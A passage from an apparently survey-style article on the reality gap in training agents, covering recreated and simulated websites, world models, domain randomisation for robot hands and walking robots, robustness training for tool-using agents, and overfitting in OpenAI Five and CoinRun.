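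World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a more recent example. The company captures the robot, its sensors, the surroundings and demonstrations of a task, and reconstructs them as an interactive simulation. It then runs the same sequence of actions on the real robot and in the simulation, without letting the robot react to what happens. In a test where two arms packed a box, the objects' real and simulated movements closely matched. The test is demanding because small errors can build up when nothing corrects them. But it covers only one sequence of actions, and a policy in training will try many others.

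World Labs reports that policies trained entirely in its simulations work on several kinds of real robot and run for hours. It describes this as learning with no real-world training data, but the simulations are built from real recordings and demonstrations. The approach therefore still needs real data, though it may need less per task.

### Recreated, recorded and invented websites

Outside developers cannot read most of a website's code because it runs on the owner's servers. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) presents VeriEnv, in which a coding agent rebuilds a site from screenshots. The agent, based on GPT-5.2, writes the pages, the server code and a database, then tests the site in a browser and fixes the faults it finds. Creating a site and its tasks takes 83.5 minutes and costs $3.60 on average.

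Each task comes with a short program that checks the answer. For instance, one task asks for the cheapest apartment listed in Columbus, Ohio. The program looks up that apartment in the database, which confirms that the task is possible and supplies the correct name and price. This avoids relying on a language model's judgement.

In a small audit of these "verifiable" tasks, four graduate students found that 90% were possible, but that the checking program gave the right verdict only 76% of the time. The most common cause was that resetting a site filled its database with different random data, so the stored answer was out of date. Such errors probably mostly led to correct answers being rejected, and rerunning the programs fixes them. The coding agent also failed to rebuild 39 of 136 sites.

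Chae and colleagues trained two small models on successful runs from the 97 remaining sites. On a shortened version of WebArena, Qwen3-4B improved from 7.9% to 13.9% and Llama-3.2-3B from 3.0% to 12.7%. On Online-Mind2Web's live sites, Qwen improved from 13.2% to 20.5% and Llama from 11.4% to 24.6%. None of the training sites appeared in the tests, so the models must have learned something general about using websites.

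*Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) combines recordings of real sites with invented sites. An agent browses a live site while software records every request and response, and later visits replay the stored responses without an internet connection. Requests contain timestamps and session codes that change on each visit, which would break a simple replay, so the system finds these and writes rules to ignore them. It keeps a recording only if an agent can complete the task in it, which yielded about 15,600 environments.

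Claude Code writes the pages of the invented sites for practising a particular skill, such as choosing a date, with a randomly chosen subject and visual style. Without the random choices, the sites all looked alike. The invented sites have no server and save changes only in the browser, so they respond to an action in 50 to 150 milliseconds instead of about 1.5 seconds.

Training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average score across three tests on live sites from 24.8% to 35.6%. Part of this gain came from first having the model imitate a larger model's successful runs. Kar and colleagues found that invented sites gave better results than recordings on Online-Mind2Web (39.2% against 35.3%) and WebTailBench (33.5% against 30.2%). Recordings gave a slightly better result on the shopping test DeepShop (35.8% against 34.2%).

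The invented sites' advantage over recordings is some evidence that responding to actions matters more than looking real. A recording contains genuine pages but can't show the result of an action that nobody took, while an invented shop can keep track of any basket. But the comparison somewhat favours the invented sites, because Kar and colleagues chose the skills for them by analysing attempts at Online-Mind2Web's own tasks, and the invented sites had their largest advantage on that test.

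### Language models that imitate an environment

A world model can simulate websites without a working copy of each one. Xiao and colleagues use their world model, WebWorld, to produce training examples. They first make a task vague, for example by changing a flight to London on 15 March into a flight to somewhere at some time. An agent carries out the vague task in the world model, and a language model then describes what the agent did as a specific task. This ensures that the simulated site can offer what the task requires. The agent then attempts the specific task, and only successful attempts go into the training data.

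With 8,000 such examples, Qwen3-8B improved from 9.8% to 20.7% on WebArena and Qwen3-14B from 15.1% to 24.3%. Xiao and colleagues also report that their world model is too optimistic and tends to predict the result the agent seems to be aiming for. An agent that clicks "Reserve" may get a confirmation even if the table is taken.

Qwen-AgentWorld extends the approach to seven kinds of environment, including command lines, phones and search engines, using more than 10 million recorded interactions. Its larger version scored 58.7 out of 100 for accuracy, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. Search was by far the hardest to imitate, with a score of 37.8, because the simulator has to reproduce facts from a web that keeps changing.

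The simulator's accuracy affected the results of training. The Qwen Team trained the same agent on simulated office and computer tasks with two simulators. The agent's score on the QwenClawBench test rose from 47.9 to 55.0 with Qwen-AgentWorld, but barely changed, to 47.8, with Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model that is less accurate as a simulator.

In another experiment, with agents that call software tools, plain simulation helped little, even with Qwen-AgentWorld. Scores fell from 32.4% to 31.5% on Tool Decathlon and rose from 21.5% to 24.6% on MCPMark. When the team gave the simulator detailed instructions for each task, the scores reached 36.1% and 33.8%. The simulator was instructed to cause errors and withhold results, but the instructions also specified the correct final state. The gain could come from harder practice, more consistent simulation or both.

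### Simulated search against a live search engine

In Qwen-AgentWorld, an agent trained with simulated search outperformed one trained with a live search engine. Both were tested on WideSearch, where an agent fills in a table with facts from the real web. The score, *item F1*, combines the share of the agent's entries that are correct with the share of required entries that it found. Both agents started from the same model, which scored 34.0%. Within the first 60 training steps, the agent trained with simulated search reached 50.3% and the one trained with live search reached 45.6%.

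The simulated searches covered invented worlds, such as a 2029 smartphone market with fictional phone models. An agent cannot answer questions about such a world from memory, so it has to search. The designers also told the simulator to keep complete answers out of the *snippets*, the short extracts listed under each search result, so an agent had to open the full page to get the details.

Both agents began by opening about 2.5 full pages per task. The agent trained in simulation increased this to 4.0, while the agent trained on live search reduced it to 1.5 because real snippets often contained enough information. The simulation was deliberately less faithful in this respect, so the agent trained in it learned a habit that live search did not reward.

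That habit probably helped on WideSearch, where a missed detail leaves a cell empty or wrong. The same habit would waste time and money on a question that a snippet already answers. The result is good evidence that a distorted simulator can teach a useful skill, but not that simulated search is generally better than real search.

The comparison also changes several things at once. Invented facts do not exist on the live web, so the two agents cannot have practised on the same questions. The Qwen Team used restricted snippets from the start of its search experiments, so there is no result for a simulator with realistic snippets. Live training accounts for 11.6 points of improvement, and the remaining 4.7 could come from the invented questions, the snippets or chance. A fairer test would train an agent on live search with shortened snippets.

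### From a world model to a real browser

In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested how well skills learned in a world model work in an ordinary browser. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, in WebWorld, while a second model proposed tasks that the agent could solve about half the time. They then gave it 150 form-filling tasks both in the world model and in the Chromium browser. The browser displayed the same artificial pages, not live sites, so the test isolates the effect of moving from predicted responses to real software.

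| Where the agent worked and how it was graded | Before training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| World model, graded by a language model | 74.9% | 79.3% |
| Browser, graded by the same language model | 31.1% | 49.8% |
| Browser, graded by a strict check of the submitted form | 25.6% | 44.4% |

Training raised strict success in the browser by 18.9 points. The gain in the world model was only 4.4 points, so the simulated score greatly understated the improvement. Training mainly taught the agent to finish its work. In the browser, the share of attempts in which it never submitted the form fell from 16.2% to 2.0%.

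The scores in the world model were still far too high. Hashmi and colleagues warn that the two settings differ in how they interpret actions, what the agent observes and how they grade the result, and that their experiment does not separate these causes. In the middle row of the table, which uses the same judge in both settings, the performance gap before training is still about 44 points, compared with 49 under the strict check. Stricter grading therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

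The world model accepted badly formed commands that the browser rejected. Before training, these commands occurred in 132 of 450 browser attempts, but at most 2.9% of attempts failed for this reason alone. A bigger problem may be that the world model sometimes displays a value the agent never entered, which makes the form look correctly completed to the judge. On tasks that ask for the cheapest option meeting several conditions, the judge accepted 40–58% of attempts in the world model, but none passed the strict check in the browser.

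### Is the web easier to simulate than the physical world?

Chae and colleagues write that web environments have a much smaller discrepancy between simulation and reality than robotics does, provided the copy faithfully reproduces the site's functions and state changes. The small gap depends mostly on that condition, since a robot simulator that faithfully reproduced every state change would have a small gap too.

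Their experiment gives the claim little support. They recreated sites from WebArena, trained agents only in the recreations and treated the WebArena originals as stand-ins for real services. The agents improved over successive rounds, and by more than agents trained with an earlier method. But WebArena's sites are also copies, so the experiment tested transfer between controlled sites. It left out most of what makes live sites difficult, and it included no robots.

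Chae and colleagues' results on live sites are more relevant, since agents trained on recreations did improve there. But they left out 80 of the 300 live tasks because the sites blocked web agents, so the test excludes one of the clearest differences between a copy and the real web. The improvement also doesn't measure how large the remaining gap is.

Kar and colleagues are more cautious about their own environments, describing their recordings as static snapshots that miss later updates and much of the complexity of dynamic sites. They also say their invented sites do not yet model every aspect of real ones. Their training raised scores by 13.7 points on new invented sites and by 10.8 on live ones. Most of the benefit seems to carry over to live sites, although the two tests used different tasks and judges.

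The web has one advantage in that software can be copied exactly. A second installation of an online shop's program follows the same rules as the first, whereas two robots from the same factory differ slightly. But this only helps a developer who has the program. A coding agent that works from screenshots has to guess what happens when a card is declined or a table has just been taken, and every response from a world model is a guess. The 44-point gap in AdvSim2Real arose on simple web forms, with no physics involved. The size of the reality gap on the web therefore depends heavily on how the developer builds the simulation. It could be very small for a company that trains an agent on a second installation of its own site, and large for an outsider who has to imitate that site from its pages.

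## Domain randomisation and adaptation

Some properties of a robot remain uncertain however carefully engineers measure it and correct its simulator. *Domain randomisation* deals with this by training the policy on many versions of the simulator, with new values for properties such as friction, weight and lighting drawn at the start of each episode. If the versions vary widely enough, the real system may behave like another version, and the policy may work on it without further training.

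The aim is to find the policy with the highest average return across all versions:

```
J_DR(π) = E[ J_ξ(π) ],  with ξ drawn from ν
```

Here ξ is one complete set of simulator settings, ν is the distribution the training program draws ξ from, and J_ξ(π) is the expected return of policy π under those settings. The formula contains no term for the real system, so success on that system depends on how well the designers choose ν.

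### Robustness and adaptation

A *robust* policy uses one behaviour that works in every version of the simulator. Suppose the simulator for the robot that holds a hammer between two fingers varies the coefficient of friction between 0.4 and 1.0. Each finger needs to press with 6.1 newtons in the most slippery version and 2.45 newtons in the least slippery. A policy that always presses with 6.2 newtons never drops the hammer, though it usually presses harder than necessary.

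Other tasks have no such safe choice. If a robot has to slide a box so that it stops one metre away, the right speed depends on the friction. A push at 2.5 metres per second sends the box about 1.6 metres if the friction coefficient is 0.2, but only about 0.6 metres if it is 0.5. An *adaptive* policy can give the box a small test push, observe how far it slides and then choose the speed. The policy needs memory to do this, because a single picture of the box does not show how slippery the floor is.

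### OpenAI's robot hand

In 2018, Andrychowicz and colleagues tested domain randomisation on a five-fingered robot hand that turned a block in its palm. Whenever the block came within about 23 degrees of the requested orientation, the hand received a new target. The score was the number of consecutive targets the hand reached before it dropped the block, spent more than 80 seconds on one target, or reached the maximum of 50.

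They first calibrated the simulator, then varied its physics in every episode:

| Property | Random variation |
|---|---|
| Size of the block | 95–105% of the base value |
| Mass of the block and parts of the hand | 50–150% |
| Surface friction | 70–130% |
| Damping in the joints | 30–300% |
| Strength of the motors' response | 75–150% |
| Limits of the joints' movement | Standard deviation of about 9 degrees |
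| Gravity, in each direction | Standard deviation of 0.4 m/s² |

They also added rough imitations of effects that the simulator lacked. Each motor had a 50% chance of responding one step (about 80 milliseconds) late for a whole episode. Slack in the simulated joints imitated the real hand's tendons, and the tracking markers on the fingertips sometimes disappeared for a second. Small random forces on the block represented any other effects the simulator left out. For tests without markers on the block, a separate network estimated the block's position from three cameras. It learned from computer-generated images with random lighting, materials and camera positions.

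The policy reached a median of 50 targets in simulation and 13 on the robot, where the ten trials ranged from 1 to 50. Because 50 was the maximum score, the true gap may have been larger. With cameras tracking the block instead of markers attached to it, the medians were 33 in simulation and 11.5 on the robot. The hand most often dropped the block while tilting its wrist down, and a policy trained with that joint locked reached a median of 28.5 on the robot.

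Andrychowicz and colleagues trained further policies with some kinds of variation removed to find out which ones mattered. They tested all five policies on the same robot, alternating between them in case the hand changed during the tests.

| Training | Median on the robot | Best of ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| All randomisation | 13 | 50 |
| No observation noise | 8.5 | 45 |
| No physics randomisation | 2 | 7 |
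| No added effects, such as delays | 2 | 16 |
| No randomisation | 0 | 6 |

Each condition has only ten trials of one policy, but the difference between full and no randomisation is large. Six of the ten trials with full randomisation beat the best trial without any. The effect of observation noise is unclear in this table, probably because the tracking markers were very accurate. With the less accurate cameras, removing the noise from training reduced the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

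Randomisation made training much slower. In a single simulator without randomisation, the policy needed only about 3 years of simulated experience and 1.5 hours of real time to reach the performance that took a hundred years and 50 hours with randomisation.

### Evidence that the hand adapted

The policy was a *recurrent* neural network, which has a form of memory because it carries an internal state from one step to the next. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared it with two versions whose policy had no memory. Those versions reached medians of 3 and 3.5 on the robot, against 13 for the recurrent policy, and often got stuck until time ran out. In a simulator without randomisation, policies with and without memory learned equally well. Memory therefore seems to have helped by letting the policy adjust to different conditions.

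The recurrent network's internal state also contained information about the block's size, although nobody had trained the policy to estimate it. After five seconds of simulated handling, a program that read only this state correctly predicted whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases.

The robot comparison is weaker evidence than the internal state, because the team tested the three designs at different times, and the hand often broke and behaved differently after repairs. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) reports that the 2018 policy's median fell from 13 to 2 when the team ran it again on updated hardware. Changes to the hand could therefore matter as much as whether the policy had memory.

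### Automatic domain randomisation

In 2018, the team spent months adjusting the ranges by hand and testing the results on the robot. Akkaya and colleagues replaced this with *automatic domain randomisation*, which widens each range as the policy improves. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Set every property to a single value, based on measurements of the real robot.
2. In some episodes, choose one property at random and fix it at the upper or lower end of its current range. Draw all other properties from their ranges, run the policy and record its score for that end.
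3. After enough episodes at that end, average the scores. If the average is above a high threshold, move the end outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a low threshold, move it inwards. Otherwise leave it in place.
4. In the remaining episodes, draw every property from its current range and train the policy as usual.

Suppose friction currently varies between 0.90 and 1.10 times its measured value, the step is 0.05, and the thresholds are 20 and 10 successes per episode. Five episodes at 1.10 give 22, 25, 18, 24 and 26 successes. The average is 23, so the upper end moves to 1.15. If the next five episodes at 1.15 average 14 successes, the upper end stays there, and if they average 8, it moves back to 1.10. The lower end moves separately, so the range can become lopsided.

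Gradual widening also speeds up training. When Akkaya and colleagues trained new policies on fixed ranges, wider ranges took longer to learn, and none of these policies improved as quickly as the one whose ranges grew.

On the block task, one policy trained with automatic randomisation ranges and another with manual ranges, each for about two weeks and with otherwise identical settings. Both reached a median score of 50 in simulation, but on the robot the automatic version reached 11.5 and the manual one 1. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the manual method, because nobody had readjusted its ranges for the new hardware. In 2018, with ranges tuned for the robot of the time, it had reached 13. Automatic widening thus did about as well as careful manual tuning, with much less work.

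The policy with the widest ranges did far better, with a median of 42 on the robot. It also trained longer and with more computing power, so the wider ranges may explain only part of the improvement.

### The Rubik's Cube

Akkaya and colleagues then trained the hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. An existing program computed the sequence of moves, and the policy only had to carry them out. Each test consisted of 26 quarter-turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube. To save effort, the team started with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is as difficult as solving it.

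| Ranges | How the system tracked the cube's faces | Completed at least half the sequence | Completed all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, two weeks of training | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, months of training | Sensors inside the cube | 60% | 20% |
| Automatic, months of training | Cameras only | 20% | 0% |

The best result, 20%, is two successes in ten trials, which is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. Completing all 43 steps 20% of the time requires a success rate of about 96% per step, if every step is equally likely to succeed. Most scrambled cubes need fewer than 26 quarter-turns, so the hand would solve a typical cube more often than it completed this test.

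Akkaya and colleagues trained their policy on about 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months. They matched the simulated cube only roughly to a real one and relied on randomisation to cover the remaining differences.

Randomised images were essential for the camera system. A network trained without them misjudged the cube's orientation by about 4 degrees in simulation but by 129 degrees on real images, which made it useless. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images.

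Further simulated tests support the idea that the policy adapts during an attempt. Across 10,000 trials, its time per flip fell by about 1.6 seconds during an attempt, to roughly 4 seconds. When the researchers erased the network's internal state or suddenly changed the physics, flips took longer, and then the policy gradually recovered. When a joint stopped working partway through, the policy failed more often at first and then improved, though it never did as well as with a fully working hand.

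A program could use the network's internal state to judge whether the cube was larger or smaller than average with over 80% accuracy, but it judged the cube's mass with only 50–60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the network mostly keeps information that affects the task. A slightly heavier cube makes turning a face only a little harder, while a larger one changes the whole grip.

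### Rapid adaptation in walking robots

A walking robot has less time to adapt than a robotic hand, because one wrong step on ice can make it fall. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained the four-legged Unitree A1 robot to adjust within a fraction of a second, using a method called rapid motor adaptation (RMA).

The training has two phases, both in simulation. In the first, reinforcement learning trains a walking policy with access to 17 numbers describing the robot's surroundings and body, such as friction, load and motor strength. One network compresses these into 8 numbers, which the policy uses to choose the robot's movements. A real robot does not have these values, so the second phase trains another network to estimate the 8 numbers from the last half second of movement. For example, if a joint moves less than usual in response to a command, the load may be heavy.

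The network's estimates will sometimes be wrong, and a network trained only on perfect walking would not have learned how to respond to the stumbles that follow. Kumar and colleagues therefore used the network's early, poor estimates to run the walking policy, and trained the network on the resulting data.

Estimating 8 compressed numbers is easier than identifying every physical property. A heavy load and weak motors can affect a leg in the same way, which makes them hard to tell apart, but the policy only needs enough information to adjust its steps. Earlier methods needed several minutes of walking to adapt to each new setting, and a robot on difficult ground could fall and break in that time.

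Training covered friction coefficients from 0.05 to 4.5, loads of up to 6 kilograms and motors at 90–110% of normal strength, all on uneven but solid ground. The real robot then walked over sand, mud, tall grass and a pile of dirt without failing in any trial. It succeeded in 80% of trials on piles of cement and pebbles, and in 70% when walking down steps on a hiking trail. The simulator contained no stairs, vegetation or sinking ground, but sinking sand may affect a leg much as some combination of slope, friction and load did in training.

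### When randomisation should work in theory

Chen and colleagues worked out conditions under which domain randomisation succeeds without any real-world training. They again measure how far a policy falls short of the best possible policy for the real system, and they assume that training finds the policy with the highest average return.

Suppose there are M versions of the simulator, all equally likely in training, and that one of them matches reality exactly. Suppose also that some policy with memory can test its surroundings, work out which version it is in, and lose at most C in return compared with the best policy for that version. The policy that training finds has at least as high an average return, so its average loss is also at most C, and its losses over all M versions add up to at most M · C. In the worst case, the entire loss falls on the version that matches reality:

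```
shortfall in reality ≤ M · C
```

With 10 versions and a C of 2, the shortfall could be as large as 20, although the average loss is only 2.

A simulator with continuous settings has infinitely many versions, so training never draws the exact real one. Chen and colleagues then require some versions to be close to reality, and the policy's return to change smoothly between them:

```
shortfall in reality ≤ C / ν_near + L · ε
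```

Here ν_near is the share of versions within a distance ε of reality, and L is an upper limit on how quickly the return changes with the settings. If versions close to reality are rare in training, the policy can do badly on them with little effect on its average return.

C depends on the length of the episode. Chen and colleagues show that with a fixed number of versions, the limit on the total shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. If an episode becomes 100 times longer, the limit is about 10 times higher, so the limit per step falls to a tenth. The agent spends some time working out which environment it is in and uses that knowledge for the rest of the episode, which generally requires memory.

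A further condition is that the agent can get from any state to any other within a limited average number of steps. Without it, testing the environment can cause permanent damage, and the shortfall can be nearly as large as the whole return. Chen and colleagues consider the condition natural for tasks such as moving a robot arm. It does not hold for a robot hand that can drop its block, or for an agent that sends an email it cannot take back.

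### The cost of wide ranges

Wider ranges are more likely to include reality, but they make versions close to reality rarer in training. If all settings vary independently and evenly, doubling the range of one property halves the share of versions near reality. Doubling ten ranges divides that share by 1,024 and multiplies the first part of the limit on the shortfall by the same amount. This is a worst case, and in OpenAI's experiments the policy trained with the widest ranges did best on the robot.

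Overly wide randomisation ranges often make a policy too cautious. A robot that has to be ready for ice at every step will walk slowly on carpet. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, therefore vary the simulation settings as widely as they can while ensuring that the policy still succeeds in at least a chosen share of episodes.

In one of Tiboni and colleagues' examples, a motorised cart has to stay in the middle of a slope of unknown steepness, and its motor can hold it on slopes of up to 30 degrees in either direction. If training draws slopes evenly from a range of up to 90 degrees each way, the cart cannot stay in place in two thirds of the episodes. Requiring the policy to succeed in 90% of episodes limits the range to about 33 degrees each way, while requiring 50% allows 60 degrees. They note that a lower required success rate can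 still produce a better policy, because the policy practises under more varied conditions.

Automatic domain randomisation needs many episodes at the ends of its ranges, about half of all training in the original system, according to Tiboni and colleagues. Their method estimates the success rate for a new range from ordinary training episodes, giving more weight to those whose settings would be more common in that range. If the success rate falls too far, the method changes the range to bring the rate back up. A robot arm trained this way pushed a real box of unknown weight and balance without further training.

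Engineers can also keep some ranges narrow by measuring the robot first, as the AdaDexTrack researchers did with the joints of their robot hand.

### Randomised training for software agents

Developers can vary an agent's tools and instructions much as engineers vary friction in a simulator. *AgentRobustBench* tests tool-using agents with 22 kinds of alteration, each based on a fault reported in real agent software or on published research. The alterations include typing errors, decoy tools, misleading tool descriptions and errors while a tool is running.

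For training, the researchers used 16 of these alterations and deliberately left out the six runtime errors, such as timeouts. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 4,000 altered examples and compared it with a public version trained by the same method on unaltered ones. The results work out to these accuracies:

| Test condition | Before this training | Trained on unaltered examples | Trained on altered examples |
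|---|---|---|---|
| No alteration | 60.8% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Decoy tools | 41.3% | 49.5% | 49.6% |
| Misleading tool information | 16.2% | 18.8% | 31.2% |
| Runtime errors | 37.1% | 32.3% | 41.2% |

Randomised training helped most with misleading tool information, and it did not reduce accuracy on unaltered tasks. It made no difference with decoy tools, although the training data included them. The researchers suspect that the model is too small to tell such tools apart.

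The improvement on runtime errors is more surprising because training included no such errors. The drop in accuracy they caused was about 27% smaller than for the model trained on unaltered examples. The researchers attribute this to greater persistence. Among the failed attempts, the agent gave up without another tool call in about 240 cases, down from 380, and made a wrong call in about 462, up from 428. Some of the extra attempts succeeded, and others failed in a different way.

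Part of this gain may come from preserving the model's existing tendency to retry. Training on unaltered examples reduced its accuracy after runtime errors from 37.1% to 32.3%, perhaps because tools never failed in those examples and retrying was never necessary. Randomised training improved accuracy by only about 4 points over the original model. The test also covers only a single error on the first tool call, with one chance to recover.

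A developer can also vary the whole program that an agent uses. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) used AI agents to set up 200 applications, from office programs to medical imaging software, with more than 10,000 tasks. One agent installed and prepared each application, and another checked screenshots and logs to see whether the setup worked. A 2-billion-parameter model then learned by imitating about 2,000 successful runs of a larger model. This is imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning, but it still shows how much variety helps.

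Training on all 200 applications raised the small model's average score from 12.7 to 22.5 out of 100. To measure transfer to new software, Aggarwal and colleagues also trained models on a quarter or half of the applications. On the applications they had trained on, these models achieved 65–87% of the improvement that came from training on all 200, but on the others they achieved only 22–27%. For example, training on a quarter of the applications raised the score on the rest from 12.3 to 14.1.

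Training on even 50 or 100 different programs did not enable this model to handle a new one as just another variation. A new program can have its own menus, terms and procedures, so it can differ by much more than a single number such as a friction value. Aggarwal and colleagues think larger models may generalise better.

*SoftwareGym* (2026) also reports a benefit from varied software. Agents trained on its artificial programs completed an average of 26.7% of test tasks over three runs, compared with 20.8% for agents trained on OSWorld. The advantage is uncertain because the ranges of individual runs overlapped, at 24.2% to 30.0% for SoftwareGym and 18.3% to 25.0% for OSWorld.

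### Effects that nobody thought to vary

Designers can only vary what they thought to include in the simulator. When Andrychowicz and colleagues gave their robot hand a sphere instead of a block, it managed only a few rotations in a row. They suggest that they had not randomised any properties related to rolling, or that a sphere is more sensitive to details missing from the simulator, such as the screw holes in the hand. The theory of Chen and colleagues does not cover such cases, because it assumes that the real world matches one of the simulated versions.

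Varying the right property can also fail if the variation has the wrong pattern. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels*, trained phone-app agents on text descriptions of the screen, which take less computation to process than images. When tested on screenshots, the agents relied on a second model, the *reader*, to turn each image into text. They completed 87.5% of tasks with perfect text but 43.0% with the reader's text.

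Adding random reading errors to the training text, at the same rate as the reader made them, raised success only to 52.0%. The reader tended to misread the same buttons and labels each time, so random noise put most of the errors in the wrong places. An element that it had misread once was misread again in 73% of cases, compared with 31% if the errors had been independent. An agent can recover from an occasional misreading by looking again, but that does not help if the reader misses the same button every time.

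Still, practice with one kind of difficulty can help with another. The AgentRobustBench team trained a model with altered requests and decoy tools but no misleading tool information. Its accuracy on misleading information rose from 18.8% to 23.0%, compared with 30.3% when training included that problem. Training on the other problems thus gave a bit over a third of the benefit of training on misleading information directly. OpenAI's hand could still turn and flip the Rubik's Cube while wearing a rubber glove or with some of its fingers tied together, though the team did not measure how much worse it did.

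Designers can also remove inputs they cannot simulate well. Andrychowicz and colleagues did not give their policy the hand's touch sensors, because the readings depend on air pressure, temperature and the shape of the contact. Leaving them out prevents the policy from relying on an unrealistic signal, but also removes information that could have helped the hand grip.

If developers can collect some real data, correcting an error directly may work better than preparing the agent for it. When Xu and Wang used about 2,000 screenshots to train the reader, success rose to 80.9%, compared with 55.6% when they used about the same number to train the agent. However, the apps display repeated screens identically, and looking up the correct text for screens in the training data achieved 70% of the reader's improvement. On apps absent from its training data, the reader made fewer errors, but the agents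 did not measurably complete more tasks.

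## Overfitting within one domain

An agent can master a game and then fail in a slightly altered version of it, even if no physics is involved and the simulator has no errors. Training can make an agent depend on details that a designer would consider irrelevant, just as it can teach an agent to exploit a simulator's errors. The training score doesn't measure this dependence, because those details are always present during training.

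### OpenAI Five against the public

OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 agent, faced almost no reality gap, but people play differently from the copies of itself that it trained against. Five days after it beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019, OpenAI opened it to the public for four days. Berner and colleagues report that it won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. Players abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some of them right after both sides had chosen their characters. Excluding the abandoned games lowers its win rate only slightly, to 99.0%, but leaves only about 4,100 games that were played to the end.

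Twenty-nine teams beat OpenAI Five, winning 42 games in total. GamesBeat reports that one team won ten times, which suggests that the team had found a repeatable method. Still, thousands of teams were looking for weaknesses, and they would have won far more often against a policy that failed whenever opponents did something unfamiliar.

OpenAI Five could also play on teams with humans, although in training copies of the same policy had controlled all five heroes on a team. OpenAI had assumed that this would need dedicated training and was surprised by how well it worked. The public played 35,466 of these mixed-team games, according to an OpenAI post quoted by Player.One. The evidence that the policy was a good teammate is mostly testers' reports that they felt supported, but it counts against the idea that the policy could only repeat what it had practised.

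The public games varied the opponents and teammates much more than the game itself. The 17 heroes that OpenAI Five supported allow about 4.9 million pairs of teams. OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of practice amount to roughly 500 million games, or about a hundred for each pair. With all 117 heroes, there would be about 22 quadrillion pairs, and nearly every game would have a new one. The 99.4% win rate is therefore no evidence of how OpenAI Five would have played with or against the other 100 heroes.

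Two results from 2018 hint that performance depended on the choice of heroes. An earlier version won two games against a strong team but lost the third, for which the audience had deliberately picked it bad heroes (OpenAI, 2018). Later that month it lost both games at the sport's main tournament, where a third party had chosen the heroes (OpenAI, *The International 2018*, 2018). Neither result isolates the cause, since weak heroes would handicap any team and the tournament opponents were much better players.

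### Adding heroes

After the 2018 tournament, OpenAI trained its agent for several weeks with up to 25 heroes. The agent played the new heroes about as well as the top 5% of human players and was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level in time for the 2019 match. OpenAI did not establish why progress was slow, but suggested that the network might be too small or that new heroes needed more practice to catch up with the old ones.

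In a separate experiment, Berner and colleagues trained new agents from scratch with hero pools of different sizes. Early training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17, which suggests that the number of heroes is itself a minor obstacle, though they warn that the slowdown could grow later in training. The two findings are compatible if the difficulty lies in adding heroes to an already strong agent. The agent would then be a beginner with the new hero while its opponents had mastered theirs, so it would lose most of its games whatever it tried.

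### Surgery

The game, the agent's inputs and its network all changed repeatedly during the ten months of training. OpenAI developed a set of techniques, called *surgery*, to keep training the old policy after each change instead of starting again. It performed more than twenty successful surgeries, about one every two weeks.

The basic aim is a new network that initially behaves exactly like the old one. Suppose engineers add an input, such as the time until certain monsters appear. If a layer of the network multiplies its inputs x by a table of weights W, the engineers extend the table with zeros:

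```
before:  y = W · x
after:   y = W · x + 0 · x_new = W · x
```

Because the weights on the new input start at zero, the network's output is unchanged and the agent loses no skill. Training then changes those weights if the input is useful. To widen an internal layer, the engineers gave the added units random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so the units did not affect the rest of the network at first. This method did not work for the network's memory, because every unit there feeds back into the others. When OpenAI doubled the memory's size, it gave the new connections random weights small enough not to reduce the agent's skill noticeably.

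Changes to the game's rules have no such exact solution, because the right behaviour may have changed too. OpenAI usually introduced each change gradually, raising the share of training games that used it from none to all. A script originally decided when to use *buyback*, which returns a dead hero to the game for a price. When OpenAI instead handed this decision to the policy all at once, the policy made it badly at first. The agent then adapted its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused buyback, and its overall skill dropped.

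When Dota 2 was officially updated, the old policy usually played well enough under the new rules to adapt smoothly with further training. OpenAI switched to a new version of the game eight days before the match with the world champions. So the need for surgery is only partly evidence of brittleness. A network with a fixed list of inputs has to be re-engineered to accept a new input, however well its skills generalise.

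Surgery left the agent weaker than it could have been. After the match, OpenAI trained a new agent, called Rerun, from scratch in the final version of the environment. Training took two months and about 20% of the computing power used in the first run, and Rerun won over 98% of its games against the old agent. Rerun benefited from settings OpenAI had worked out during the first run, so habits left over from earlier versions of the game may explain only part of the difference. Retraining from scratch after each of twenty changes would have taken about 40 months.

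### How many levels an agent needs

Dota 2 is too large for a controlled study of overfitting, so researchers built simpler games that a program can generate in unlimited numbers. The classic example is CoinRun, from Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent has to run and jump past obstacles to a coin at the far right of each level. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on different numbers of levels, with the same total amount of practice, and tested them on new levels from the same generator:

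| Training levels | Solved in training | Solved on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

Of the agents in the table, the one trained on 100 levels scored highest in training and lowest on new levels, so a developer who looked only at training scores would have picked the one that generalized worst.

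The number of levels needed depends on the network and the game. A simpler network trained on 16,000 levels solved 87.6% of new ones, fewer than the better network solved after training on 2,000. In randomly generated mazes, where the agent saw only its immediate surroundings, the generalisation gap was still about one point with 64,000 training levels and disappeared at 128,000.

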